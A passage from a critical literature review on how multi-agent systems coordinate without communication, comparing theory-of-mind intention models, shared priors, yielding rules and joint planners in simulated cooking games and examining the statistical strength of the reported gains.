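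In cooking games where every agent sees the whole kitchen, every movement is common knowledge, provided the agents also know that the game works this way. Halpern and Moses make the same point about processors that share a memory. If the processors' knowledge comes only from that memory, all levels of group knowledge are equivalent, so anything one processor knows is common knowledge.

Bob's movement is common knowledge, but the intention behind it may not be. Two cooks who see him step left can draw different conclusions if one thinks he walks efficiently and the other thinks he wanders. Each can calculate the other's belief from the history everyone saw only if they have the same starting probabilities and the same model of planning, and know that they do.

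With a wall between the cooks, even the movements are no longer common knowledge. If Bob takes the vegetables from the pantry while Ann is in the kitchen, she finds out when she sees the empty box. Bob doesn't know that she has found out until he comes back and sees her looking at it, and she may not notice that he saw her. Each discovery adds at most one level of mutual knowledge.

Uncertain timing can have the same effect even if every message arrives. In an example by Halpern and Moses, two robots know that a message takes either no time or a fixed delay. If the delay is five seconds, the sender must wait five seconds to be sure that the receiver knows the message. It must wait another five to be sure that the receiver knows that the sender knows this. Each further level takes five more seconds, so the robots never reach common knowledge. They would reach it after five seconds if they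 shared a clock and the message included the time it was sent.

Strictly speaking, this argument also rules out new common knowledge among people, since no two listeners take in a sentence at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses therefore define weaker states that real systems can reach. One is knowledge that everyone acquires within a short interval, which is enough for actions that have to happen within that interval of each other, as in most kitchen work.

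### Theories that require mutual belief

Some older theories of teamwork made mutual belief part of what it means to act as a team. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) summarises two of them and presents STEAM, a working system that draws on both.

In the theory of *joint intentions*, which Cohen and Levesque published in 1991, a team is committed to a goal when its members mutually believe that they have not yet reached it, that they all want to reach it, and that each will hold to it until they mutually believe it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. A member who privately discovers that one of these conditions holds can stop pursuing the goal, but is then committed to making the discovery a mutual belief. In Cohen and Levesque's example, drivers in a convoy owe each other this news, unlike drivers in ordinary traffic, who coordinate by following signs.

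The commitment is to the joint goal. A cook who leaves the onions to fetch plates has not given up on the soup. Under the theory, when any cook can take any task, she can therefore switch subtasks without telling anyone, unless the team had also formed a joint intention about the onions.

The 1996 version of *SharedPlans*, by Grosz and Kraus, covers the division of labour in more detail. Members must mutually believe in a common recipe, though it may be incomplete. For each step, they must believe that whoever is doing it has a way to do it, but they needn't know the details. Members also intend *that* their teammates succeed, which gives them a reason to help. If nobody has taken a step yet, each member intends that somebody will, and may volunteer or persuade another to do it. This comes close to fluid task allocation. A cook who finishes a step needn't always report it, but must if the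 team's next step depends on the others knowing, as when nobody can serve until they know the soup is ready. Likewise, a cook who abandons a step should tell the others if they couldn't otherwise fill the gap.

Tambe turned these ideas into rules because simulated helicopter pilots with hand-written coordination plans kept failing. In one run, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander finished fighting and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position. Under STEAM, a pilot who learns that a team activity is over or has become impossible must tell the team before stopping. If a pilot fails in a role the activity depends on, the others look for a substitute, ruling out anyone whose current job is equally critical. They then announce the change and cancel the substitute's old duties.

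All this talking is expensive, so a STEAM agent sends a message only if

τ × C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that the team doesn't already share the information, C_mt is the penalty for acting on different beliefs, and C_c is the cost of the message. To estimate τ, the agent assumes that teammates in the same place can see whatever it sees. Pilots flying in clear weather therefore don't announce that they have reached a waypoint, but in poor visibility they do.

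Tambe compared agents that followed this rule with "cautious" agents that always communicated and "reckless" ones that rarely did. The cautious teams sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the teams following the rule. In the attack mission, a reckless team of four got stuck on the way for lack of one necessary message. In a transport mission, a reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, but it performed badly when Tambe delayed some of the helicopters. The teams differed in when they sent messages, not in how well they inferred intentions, so the comparison shows that too little communication can harm coordination, but not how much of that harm an intention model could prevent.

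When agents cannot send messages, only visible actions can create the mutual belief that these theories require. Finishing a subtask often leaves a trace, such as a bowl of chopped onions on the counter, but dropping one before starting it does not. A cook who planned to serve the soup but leaves it to her teammate looks the same as one who never meant to serve it. Lim and colleagues' agents follow a yielding rule that produces this kind of silent withdrawal, which is safe only if the teammate really is taking the subtask.

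Some systems coordinate without mutual belief. Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, had language-model agents schedule meeting rooms by proposing changes to whichever parts of a shared timetable had the most faults. The agents exchanged no messages and did not reason about each other's intentions. They solved 48.5% of the problems, compared with 11.1% for agents that held a conversation and 1.5% for agents under a manager, with 270 trials for each method. When two proposals conflicted, however, the system kept the one that scored better, so duplicated effort did little damage to the timetable. Two cooks who set off for the same onion have no such system to resolve the conflict for them.

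### Common ground as a shortcut

People often coordinate without thinking about each other's thoughts. Drivers keep to their side of the road and wonder what another driver believes only when someone comes towards them in the wrong lane. In *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (2024), Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn built a simulation in which *common ground*, information that agents share and know they share, similarly replaces active modelling of each other's thoughts.

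In a cooperative card game, two agents hold seven cards each from a deck numbered 2 to 99 and take turns adding at least two cards to four piles, two counting up and two counting down. They can't talk or see each other's hands. If an agent plays too many cards, it may block its partner's cards, but if it plays too few, its own may be blocked. Each agent watches how eagerly its partner plays and adjusts its own eagerness to match. It assumes that common ground exists once its partner's behaviour has stopped changing and its own adjustments no longer improve the score. It then stops modelling its partner and keeps its strategy fixed.

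Over 100 rounds of 50 games, pairs that had learned to play together scored between 87 and 90, and their scores stayed stable after both agents stopped modelling each other. They did better than agents that played only for their own benefit, by about 2.6 points as implied by the statistics that van der Meulen and colleagues report. This difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

The modelling here is much simpler than inferring an intention, since each agent tracks only its partner's general eagerness, not what the partner is trying to do with a particular card. The resulting behaviour resembles one of Boutilier's learned conventions. It may not be the best convention available, because agents that have stopped modelling each other will not discover a better strategy.

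Each agent also decides privately that common ground exists and can't check whether its partner agrees. If one agent fixes its strategy too early while the other is still adapting, the pair slowly drifts back towards selfish play. If both are wrong, the decline is rapid, and an agent can stop it only by modelling its partner again.

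## The direct test: planners with and without an intention model in a cooking game

Lim and colleagues tested whether an intention model helps by building two kinds of simulated cook that use the same planner. One has no intention model, and the other combines an intention model with the yielding rule. Both played with people and with other simulated cooks.

On four of the five maps, each soup takes three onions, which the cooks must pick up, chop and cook in the same pot before they scoop out the soup and serve it. On the fifth, it takes three different vegetables. A soup earns 150 points, minus one for every timestep between the order appearing and a cook serving it. Nothing else earns points, so a team can raise its score by serving more soups or serving them sooner.

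### How the cooks choose a subtask

The planner without an intention model gives every subtask an internal reward. Picking up an ingredient is worth 10, chopping it 20, cooking it 40, scooping out the soup 50 and serving it 100. The internal rewards don't count towards the team's score. Their purpose is to make a cook finish one order before starting the next. From each reward the planner subtracts one point for every step the cook would have to walk, and it then chooses a subtask g in state s with probability

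P(g | s) ∝ exp(β × (R′(g) − c(g | s)))

where R′ is the internal reward, c is the walking distance and β is 0.5. A standard search method called A* then finds the shortest route. At this value of β the cook is fairly erratic when two subtasks are nearly equal. If they carry the same reward and one is two steps farther away, the cook picks the farther one 27% of the time.

When the rewards differ, they usually outweigh the distances. Suppose a pot of soup is ready and another order is waiting. Ann is 5 steps from the pot, and Bob is 20 steps from the pot and 1 step from an onion. For Bob, scooping the soup is worth 50 − 20 = 30 and the onion is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so he heads for the soup with odds of about 36,000 to 1. Ann also heads for the soup, and by the time she reaches it, Bob has walked 5 steps away from the onion and has to walk back.

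A cook with the intention model would notice the clash from Ann's first step. It infers her subtask from her last action. For each subtask, it draws 100 samples of what she would do and counts how many match her actual action. It adds one to the count for every action, so that none has zero probability, and applies Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities for all subtasks. If all 100 samples for the soup begin with a step left and none of the samples for the onions do, one step left gives odds of 101 to 1 that she wants the soup rather than the onions.

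At the next timestep the cook starts again from equal probabilities. If Ann takes five steps towards the soup and then one step back towards the onions to let somebody pass, an observer who combines the evidence from all six steps, with each step changing the odds ninefold, would still favour the soup by 6,561 to 1. Lim and colleagues' cook would favour the onions by 101 to 1 until her next step corrected it. Wang and colleagues' agents instead infer the whole allocation from everything the cooks have done so far.

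Lim and colleagues considered basing the prior on the planner's own formula, which would have made nearby and valuable subtasks more probable from the start. They kept the equal probabilities as a cautious choice for modelling people.

The belief affects the cook's behaviour only through the yielding rule. The cook estimates what its chosen subtask would be worth to each teammate. Since all agents have the same internal rewards, it only needs to compare distances. If the cook believes a closer teammate intends to do the same subtask, it removes that subtask from its list and plans again. Bob would therefore turn back to the onion after one step instead of five.

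### The trial with people and programs

Lim and colleagues recruited 111 people, with an average age of 22.6, and assigned them at random to three kinds of team. Twenty-seven played with a planner that had no intention model, 28 played with a planner that had one, and the other 56 were paired with each other. Everyone practised for 150 timesteps and then played all five maps in random order, for 500 timesteps each. Human pairs could not discuss strategy, exclaim, gesture or make eye contact, because the simulated cooks could not communicate either. Lim and colleagues also ran 30 simulations of each possible pairing of the two kinds of simulated cook.

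Human pairs scored highest of all, and pairs of planners without the model scored lowest. The three comparisons that Lim and colleagues had planned in advance all favoured the cook with the model:

| Partner | Points gained by using a cook with the model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the model | 26.8 | 16.5 to 37.1 |
| Planner with the model | 60.9 | 50.2 to 71.6 |
| Person | 121.8 | 69.7 to 173.9 |

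All three differences were significant (p < 0.001), but with enough simulation runs even a small difference becomes significant, so the size of the differences matters more. Pairs without the model averaged 488 points across the five maps. Giving one cook the model raised this average by about 5%, and giving both cooks the model raised it by about 18%. A pair that served four soups could gain 27 points by serving each one seven timesteps sooner.

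The gain with human partners was much larger, though the estimate is less precise because it compares two groups of fewer than 30 people. The gain may be larger because people also give way. A planner without the model never does, so a cook that follows the yielding rule can prevent a clash with it only when the cook is the farther of the two, because both carry on when the cook is closer.

Human pairs may have done best for reasons other than reading intentions. The fifth map has a winding circuit with a chopping board that the cooks can reach from both sides. One cook can pick up and chop an onion in a single step, and the other can collect it from the far side and bring it to the pot in three steps. A cook working alone needs eight. Lim and colleagues saw some human pairs discover this way of splitting the work, but their simulated cooks had no way of learning to pass ingredients. Once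 a pair has found this plan, they could follow it out of habit, without reading each other's intentions.

*Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (2025) makes the general point with the example of someone opening a door for a colleague. That person may have considered what the colleague wants or may always open doors, and neither the colleague nor an onlooker can tell which. The human scores show that silent pairs can coordinate better than either kind of simulated cook, but they don't show how the pairs do it.

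### Long walks and lopsided kitchens

Lim and colleagues expected the model to help most where duplicated trips are long and where the cooks have advantages at different subtasks. To compare maps, they divided every team's score by the average score of two planners without the model on the same map. By this measure, the benefit was largest on the two open maps, where the subtasks are far apart, and on the winding circuit. This fits the corridor example, in which noticing a clash early saves more steps when the walk is longer.

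But the measure exaggerates the pattern because the planners' scores varied so much from map to map. The last column below shows the result if the intention model had added the same 26.8 points on every map.

| Map | Layout | Average for two planners without the model | 26.8 points as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Open, subtasks far apart | 131 | 20% |
| b | Open, subtasks far apart | 200 | 13% |
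| e | Winding circuit | 420 | 6% |
| d | Each cook has different advantages | 690 | 4% |
| c | Each cook has different advantages | 998 | 3% |

Maps a, b and e would show the largest relative gains even if the intention model added the same number of points on every map. On map a, two planners without the model scored fewer points in 500 timesteps than one promptly delivered soup earns, so almost any improvement looks large. The long distances are probably one reason for the low scores, so five maps are too few to easily separate the effect of distance from the effect of a low baseline. A fairer test would keep the kitchen the same and move the subtasks farther apart.

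The second expectation failed. On maps c and d, where for example the left cook has a shorter walk from the pots to the serving point, the model brought no comparable relative benefit, which surprised Lim and colleagues. One likely reason is that the yielding rule settles one clash at a time. To exploit a lopsided kitchen, the left cook should leave the onions to the right cook and concentrate on serving, even when the left cook is closer to an onion. The rule never produces this division of work, because it only compares the cooks' distances to a subtask that both already want.

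Prediction can help in such kitchens when the agents are trained rather than planning their actions. Ruhdorfer (2023), in *Into the Minds of the Chefs*, trained agents to predict their partners while learning to play with a varied population, and found the clearest improvement on a layout called Asymmetric Advantages. When ordinary agents trained with copies of themselves on that layout, the agent on the right typically learned only to put onions in pots, because its partner always delivered the soup. With a partner that didn't deliver, the team scored zero. Lim and colleagues' planner will serve a waiting soup whatever it expects of its partner, so it can't fail in this way and has less to gain from noticing that a partner is neglecting a role.

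### Reading intentions or giving way

Lim and colleagues added the intention model and the yielding rule at once, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

The rule could have helped even without the intention model, which affects the cook's planning only through that rule. A cook could leave a subtask to any teammate who is closer, without watching what the teammate does. In the soup example, Bob would see that Ann is closer to the pot and take the onion immediately. He would do slightly better than with the intention model, because he would not have to wait for her first step.

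Such a cook chooses badly when the closest teammate is busy with something else. If Ann is beside the pot but leaving to serve another soup, Bob should fetch the soup himself. With an intention model he would do so, while with a rule based only on distance he would wait for a cook who isn't coming. How often this happens depends on the partner. A planner without the model chooses its subtask by a formula that uses only what everyone can see. Another program that knew the formula could often predict the planner's choice before it moved, and would learn from watching it only when several subtasks were about equally attractive. People don't follow the formula, so an intention model could help more with human partners. Even so, the 121.8 points with human partners could be due in good part to the cook simply getting out of the way.

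The test lacks a third type of cook that yields according to distance alone. If this cook scored lower than the full model, the difference would measure the value of reading intentions, while an equal score would mean the benefit comes from the yielding rule. Wang and colleagues ran a related comparison between agents that update their beliefs about the allocation of tasks and agents that keep their first guess.

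*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) describes an experiment that does half of this separation by keeping the decision rule fixed and changing what the agents know. In a simulated warehouse, four robots had 50 timesteps to complete 12 tasks, and each robot could do only one of the two types of task. A robot always went to the nearest task of its type that it believed was unfinished and unclaimed. When the robots announced only the tasks they had finished, teams completed all 12 tasks in 13% of runs. When they also announced which task they had chosen, the completion rate rose to 98%, and duplicated work fell from about 15 actions per run to none.

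In another version, each task had only one robot that could do it. The success rate was 93% with or without messages, because two robots could never choose the same task.

Knowing who has taken what can therefore help agents a great deal if they already have a rule for using that knowledge. But the robots learned of one another's choices from messages, which are exact and can arrive soon after a robot has chosen. An agent that infers a teammate's choice from movement may be wrong, and it has to wait until the teammate has set off. Timing mattered a lot in the warehouse. With eight robots and 24 tasks, the best sparse messaging scheme succeeded in 96% of runs. When the researchers limited how much each robot could send at once, average traffic was only 10 to 23% lower, but the success rate dropped to between 2% and 11%. They suggest that the limit delayed or suppressed the claims that robots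 needed when choosing.

The warehouse robots could also yield to a closer teammate if they had received its status. The published comparisons do not test this rule separately, so they do not show how well agents could coordinate by yielding without any knowledge of intentions.

### What the planner was up against

Lim and colleagues' "optimal" planner plans only one subtask ahead, so only its routes are optimal, even for a cook working alone. When two cooks use it, the internal rewards that keep each of them on track also send both to the same pot.

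The size of the gain therefore depends partly on how the designers set those rewards. If the reward for scooping were 20 instead of 50, a 20-step walk would cancel it out for Bob, and he would choose the onion with odds of 90 to 1. Ann, 5 steps from the pot, would still go for the soup, so the clash would disappear without either of them modelling the other. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the rewards or β to data. They say that tuning could improve their model, but it could also have improved the planner without an intention model, which would leave a smaller gain.

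A stronger planner was already available for comparison. The year before, Carroll and colleagues had published their joint planner for a similar kitchen. It chooses the best plan for both cooks together, so it would have sent Bob to the onion before anyone moved. Two copies of it outscored pairs of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Running pairs of joint planners on Lim and colleagues' maps would have shown how many points the teams lost by not planning together, and how many of those points the intention model recovered. Joint planning takes a lot of computation, and Carroll and colleagues could do it on only two of their five layouts, so the comparison might not have been possible on every map or with larger teams.

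A fixed convention would have been easier to include. Lim and colleagues excluded procedures drilled in advance because they were interested in cooks who have never worked together. That is a good reason to leave conventions out of the trials with people, but it is less convincing for two copies of the same program, which could follow a rule such as "the cook who starts on the left scoops and serves" without any training. If cooks following that rule had performed as well as those with the intention model, the simulations would have shown only that some way of dividing the work is better than none.

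The results with people are harder to explain away, because a joint planner might well have done badly in those trials. Carroll and colleagues' joint planner did badly with the program that imitated human play. Giving a planner the exact program it would be playing with helped, but giving it an inaccurate model of human play could make the results much worse, because the cooks got stuck. Lim and colleagues' intention model is crude, yet scores with real people were clearly higher with it. Its short memory may have helped, because a wrong guess lasts only until the partner's next informative step.

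### Is the benefit more than additive?

Lim and colleagues conclude that intention models have a "super-additive, synergistic effect", meaning that each extra cook with the model adds more than the one before. The results for pairs support this, since the first cook with the model added 26.8 points and the second added 60.9. The difference is 34 points, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way, based on a rough calculation from the published intervals.

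This is more than we would expect from the yielding rule. In a pair, each cook is the farther one about half the time, so the first cook with the model should prevent half the clashes and the second the other half, giving two equal gains. The scoring may explain some of the excess. Suppose each cook with the model saves the team 20 timesteps, and the next soup would otherwise be ready 30 timesteps after the game ends. One such cook would not save enough time to serve that soup, but two would. The second cook would then appear to contribute much more than the first, though both saved the same amount of time.

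Lim and colleagues based their conclusion on a different result, from teams of two, three and four simulated cooks. They fitted an equation of the form

score = a + b × N + c × M + d × N × M

where N is the number of cooks in the team and M is the number with the intention model. They found that d, the interaction between the two, was 15.7 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 27.7.

In this equation, giving one more cook in a team of N an intention model always adds c + d × N points, however many of the others already have one. In a team of four, the fourth model adds as much as the first. The equation can't represent increasing returns within a team, so no value of d could be evidence for them. A positive d means that an intention model adds more points in a larger team, whether or not the additional teammates have one. That is plausible, since more cooks in the same kitchen will clash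 more often. To test for super-additivity, Lim and colleagues would have needed a term such as M², which allows each additional model to add more than the last.

Even the effect of team size on the intention model's benefit depends on measuring that benefit in points. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (2025) explains that two factors whose effects simply add up on one scale can interact on another. In the cooking game, each additional cook raised the team's score by about 378 points. In pairs, each cook with the model added an average of 44 points, or 9% of the 488 points that pairs earned without it. If each cook with the model also added 9% to the score of a team of three that earned 866 points without it, that would be 78 points per cook, 34 more than in pairs. Lim and colleagues found an increase of less than half that, so in percentage terms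 an intention model may have been worth less in larger teams.

The larger teams also had few runs. Each mix of three cooks had nine runs per map, and each mix of four had two, so the average for four cooks with the model is based on ten runs.

The statistical method may make the evidence look firmer than it is. In the main comparisons, Lim and colleagues allowed each map its own average score but assumed that the model helped equally on all of them, although their results for individual maps suggest that it did not. For the larger teams, they say only that the analysis included "random effects by map", which leaves it unclear whether the benefit could vary. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated data with no interaction and measured how often an analysis would find one anyway. The intended rate was 5%, but when the analysis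 did not let effects vary between the units of the study, the rate was 17% with four repeated observations per condition and 40% with sixteen. Letting effects vary reduced it to about 6%. Barr's simulated studies had 24 units and a different design, so these rates do not carry over directly to five maps, but they make a p-value of 0.011 for the interaction less persuasive. Similarly, the narrow intervals for the pairs describe how the cooks perform on these five maps and are a poor guide to how they would perform in a new kitchen.

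### Related results since 2020

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or critique of the study. *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent based on Theory of Mind in Guandan* (2024), a paper on language models playing a Chinese card game, cites the study as a case where theory of mind improved artificial agents' performance.

Similar comparisons have given mixed results. Mu and colleagues paired language-model agents with a greedy planner and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning in the 2019 version of the cooking game. Agents that reasoned at order 1 finished in 56.0 timesteps on average, against 64.6 for those at order 0. Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo (2025), in *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems*, studied robots that have to share out tasks without messages. Robots that considered how others would interpret their movements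 did better than robots that only interpreted the others' movements and robots that chose tasks greedily. The most successful robots also moved in ways that made their intentions easier to read, so their advantage did not come from inference alone.

*Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) found no benefit from an agent that predicted its human partner's choice in a simulated rescue task. In its simulations of paired agents, pairs did better when only one agent predicted the other than when both did, whereas Lim and colleagues' best simulated pairs had two cooks with the model. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Seow and colleagues' agents choose a room at the same moment, so neither can react to the other's first move, and two agents that each adjust to the other can easily adjust in the same direction. Lim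 and colleagues' cooks see every step, and under their yielding rule usually only one gives way, because two cooks are rarely at exactly the same distance from the pot.

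## Simulations of agents that infer the whole division of labour

Lim and colleagues' cooks each choose a subtask, then give it up if a closer teammate seems to intend to do it. Wang and colleagues' agents instead each infer who on the team is doing what, themselves included, and then do the part this inference assigns them. This method, *Bayesian Delegation*, needs no separate rule for yielding. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of the agent with components removed, which helps to separate the benefit of watching teammates from the benefit of a good first guess.

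### One belief about the whole team

Each agent keeps a probability for every possible allocation. It rules out any allocation that includes a subtask nobody can start yet, such as plating a tomato that is still whole. Among the rest, it favours those that the team can finish quickly:

P(allocation) ∝ Σ 1 / V(subtask)

The sum runs over the subtasks in the allocation. V is roughly the number of steps the assigned agent is expected to need to finish a subtask.

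In the short corridor, A and B both start nearer to X, on the left, than to Y, on the right. This example compares only the two allocations that divide the work. If A takes X and B takes Y, they need 2 and 4 steps, so the weight is 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75. If A takes Y and B takes X, they need 5 and 3 steps, so the weight is 1/5 + 1/3 ≈ 0.53. Scaling the two weights to sum to 1 gives the first allocation a probability of 0.58. An agent always acts on the most likely allocation, so A heads for X and B for Y, as in the best joint plan.

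The agents then revise these probabilities as everyone moves. They multiply the prior probability of each allocation by the probability of every action so far, assuming that each agent is doing the subtask it has in that allocation. They calculate the action probabilities by inverse planning, with β set to 1.3. Each move carries a penalty of 1.1 points, so an agent that has X is 2.2 points better off stepping left than right. One step left therefore multiplies the odds that it has X rather than Y by exp(1.3 × 2.2), or about 17. If B steps left while A stands still, the probability that A has X and B has Y falls from 0.58 to about 0.07, so A should go to Y. The agents return to the prior whenever somebody finishes a subtask or a new one becomes possible.

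An agent ignores what it knows about which subtask it has been pursuing. It reasons as an outside observer would, from the history that everyone saw, and treats its own movements as evidence about its own subtask. Two agents running the same program therefore have the same prior and evidence, and they reach nearly the same conclusion. If A and B both step left, the two steps cancel out as evidence, so the conclusion depends on the prior. Both agents conclude that X belongs to A, and B turns round.

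The agents' conclusions can differ slightly because each agent estimates costs with a partly random search. In one salad run that Wang and colleagues describe, both agents were unsure at first who would chop the lettuce. Their beliefs converged as they moved, and both later settled on the same order for assembling the salad, out of three possible orders.

Once an agent has picked an allocation, it plans its moves. If its teammates have other subtasks, it predicts each teammate's route by assuming that everyone else stands still, then plans its own route around those routes. If it shares a subtask with a teammate, it computes the best joint plan, as if one planner controlled them both, and carries out its own half. This is similar to Carroll and colleagues' joint planner, but for one subtask at a time. Joint planning allows cooks to pass food across a counter even though nobody programmed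 them to.

### Watching teammates or guessing well

Wang and colleagues used three kitchens that differ only in their counters. In the open kitchen the cooks can reach everything. The partly divided kitchen has a counter down the middle with a narrow gap, and in the fully divided kitchen each cook must stay on one side. The cooks made a plate of chopped tomato, separate plates of tomato and lettuce, or a salad with both on one plate. Each type of agent played all nine combinations of kitchen and recipe 20 times with copies of itself. Four simpler agents served as comparisons:

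- Fixed Beliefs never revises the prior.
- Uniform Priors revises its beliefs but starts by treating all possible allocations as equally probable.
- Divide and Conquer revises its beliefs but rules out allocations in which two cooks share a subtask.
- Greedy takes the subtask it can finish soonest.

| Agent | Steps, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Shuffles, two cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 1.0 |
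| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 2.6 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 56.8 | 5.3 |
| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 13.1 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 17.2 |

Bayesian Delegation took half as long as Greedy, but it kept most of this advantage when the agents stopped learning from each other's behaviour. With two cooks, revising beliefs saved about 2 steps, which is about the size of the standard error and so could be due to chance. With three cooks, it saved about 7 steps, or about 2.4 times the standard error. Starting from the good prior instead of a uniform one saved 15 steps with two cooks and 22 with three.

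Two copies of Fixed Beliefs do well because their shared prior works like a convention. Both calculate which allocation is quickest and do their own part of it, as A and B did in the corridor. Agents with uniform priors have no such starting point, and they have no evidence until one of them moves. They face the same problem each time the list of possible subtasks changes.

With three cooks there are more possible allocations of tasks, and more of them are nearly as good as the best. Small differences between the cooks' estimates are therefore more likely to lead them to choose different allocations, which may be why revising beliefs helped more with three cooks. Even so, the third cook reduced the number of steps by less than one under Bayesian Delegation and increased it by almost four under Fixed Beliefs.

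Wang and colleagues did not time an agent that had uniform priors and never revised them. Revising beliefs might have saved much more time for an agent with a poor prior than it did for one with a good prior.

### Kitchens where either cook can do everything

The fully divided kitchen is a poor test of coordination when any agent can take any task, because the counter determines much of who can do what. Neither cook can complete a recipe alone there, and Greedy cannot plan a handover, so it failed in all 60 runs. Each failure counted as 100 steps, and this kitchen accounts for nearly two thirds of Bayesian Delegation's overall lead over Greedy.

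Wang and colleagues give results for each setting, which produce these averages for pairs of identical agents:

| Agent | Open | Partly divided | Fully divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 37.6 | 37.8 | 31.0 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 39.1 | 40.7 | 31.3 |
| Uniform Priors | 53.2 | 56.3 | 40.0 |
| Divide and Conquer | 52.5 | 62.5 | 99.7 |
| Greedy | 50.4 | 63.0 | 100.0 |

Excluding the fully divided kitchen, Bayesian Delegation's lead over Greedy shrinks from 36 steps to 19, while its lead over Fixed Beliefs is still about 2. Bayesian Delegation was faster than Fixed Beliefs in five of the nine settings, slower in three and level in one. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

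Of these agents, Divide and Conquer comes closest to simply seeing what a teammate is doing and then doing something else. Yet it was no faster than Greedy in the two kitchens where either cook can do everything. This may be because the recipes involve combining items. If one cook is holding the lettuce and the other the plate, one of them has to put their item down so that the other can combine the two. Divide and Conquer has no plan for this because it cannot represent a shared subtask.

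An earlier version of the study supports the same conclusion. In the partly divided kitchen, Wang and colleagues found that an agent that planned jointly but did not revise its beliefs was faster than one that revised its beliefs but did not plan jointly. Their full agent had the most difficulty in the open kitchen, where movements are more ambiguous. A cook moving down might be fetching a plate, walking around a teammate towards the food, or getting out of the way. When agents can take any subtask, each therefore has more to infer, and its teammates' movements can also be harder to interpret.

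Wang and colleagues compared their agents with an optimal, centrally controlled team, but they show its times only as dashed lines on charts. The salad results allow a rough comparison. Bayesian Delegation made the salad in 31 steps in the fully divided kitchen, 49 in the partly divided one and 54 in the open one. The gap in the partly divided kitchen's counter removes almost no options, because the cooks can still pass food over the rest of it. An optimal team should therefore need no more than about 31 steps there, and Bayesian Delegation took about 18 more.

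The large variation between runs suggests that about a quarter of the salad runs in the partly divided kitchen reached the 100-step limit, while the others took about 30 steps. In the open kitchen, more than a third seem to have reached the limit. In *Resonating Minds*, Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021) reran the original program and also found that it performed worst on the salad in these two kitchens. These are the settings where either cook can do any subtask and the pair must also agree on an order.

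The prior may explain part of the distance from the optimum, because it can favour a plan that is poor for the team. It gives a weight of 1.05 to an allocation whose subtasks take 1 and 20 steps, but 0.5 to one whose subtasks take 4 steps each, which would finish 16 steps sooner. The agents also cannot tell when they have done their part of a shared subtask. A cook who has passed the lettuce across for chopping could fetch a plate, but Wang and colleagues' agent treats the chopping as its own subtask until the lettuce is chopped.

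### Partners that choose differently

A shared prior loses much of its value when the partner doesn't use it. Wang and colleagues paired each type of agent with every other type, without any practice. Averaged over these partners, Bayesian Delegation took 48.3 steps, Uniform Priors 48.8 and Fixed Beliefs 50.0. These averages are not strictly comparable because each leaves out pairs of the agent's own type, so only the other agents' averages include the strong Bayesian Delegation agent as a partner. Bayesian Delegation took 51.5 steps and Fixed Beliefs 53.9 with the three partners they had in common.

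The overall averages hide a larger effect. Greedy never takes its partner into account, so any adjustment has to come from the other cook. The averages below cover only the open and partly divided kitchens:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 37.7 | 50.2 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 39.9 | 56.4 |
| Uniform Priors | 54.8 | 53.0 |

Two Greedy agents took 56.7 steps in these kitchens. Replacing one with Fixed Beliefs made almost no difference, while replacing one with Bayesian Delegation saved more than 6 steps. The difference between the two replacements is about three times its standard error. Uniform Priors was 15 steps slower than Fixed Beliefs when each played with a copy of itself, but about 3 steps faster when each played with a Greedy partner.

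This is the study's best evidence that learning from a teammate's behaviour helps. When both cooks share the good prior, it accounts for most of the benefit, but belief revision matters more when the partner follows a different rule. With Divide and Conquer as the partner, Bayesian Delegation and Fixed Beliefs took almost exactly the same time. Divide and Conquer revises its beliefs, so at least one member of the pair can adapt in either case.

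All these partners still work from the same list of subtasks and usually take efficient routes, as inverse planning assumes. They differ only in how they choose a subtask. A person might pursue a subtask that is not on the list, or stop halfway to think.

### Comparison with human observers

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model's inferences matched those of people watching the cooks. They recruited 60 people online and kept the 45 whose answers to practice questions showed that they understood the task. Each participant watched six short scenes of two cooks and made 51 judgments, using a slider to rate how likely it was that a particular cook was doing a subtask or that both were doing it together.

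In one scene, a cook puts a chopped tomato on the counter. The cook could be passing it on for plating or freeing the knife for the lettuce, and the next few steps make the first explanation more probable. In the earlier version of the study, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the full model's probabilities and the average human judgments. The correlation was 0.64 for a model that started with a prior based on distance and never revised its beliefs, and 0.29 for one that always gave all allocations equal probability. The prior again accounts for most of the improvement, but people also seem to revise their views much as the model does.

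For the later version, Wang and colleagues fitted β to the human judgments, so some of the agreement results from that fitting. The participants also only watched, had time to think about each scene, and were asked directly who was doing what. A person busy with their own cooking may not infer this.

### Following a partner's lead

An agent can also use a partner's intentions to decide what to join in with. Pöppel and colleagues built agents that hold beliefs about their own goals, such as which soup to make, and their own intentions, such as picking up an onion. To read a partner's intentions, an agent asks what it would do itself if it had each possible intention, and compares the answers with what the partner did. It then shifts its own beliefs towards the partner's:

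new belief = own belief + K × (partner's belief − own belief)

K is the agent's *susceptibility*, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent gives onion soup and tomato soup equal probability as its own goal, but is 90% sure that its partner is making onion soup. With K at 0.4, its own probability for onion soup rises from 0.5 to 0.66. The agent then checks which actions the kitchen currently allows, so it doesn't copy an intention it cannot carry out.

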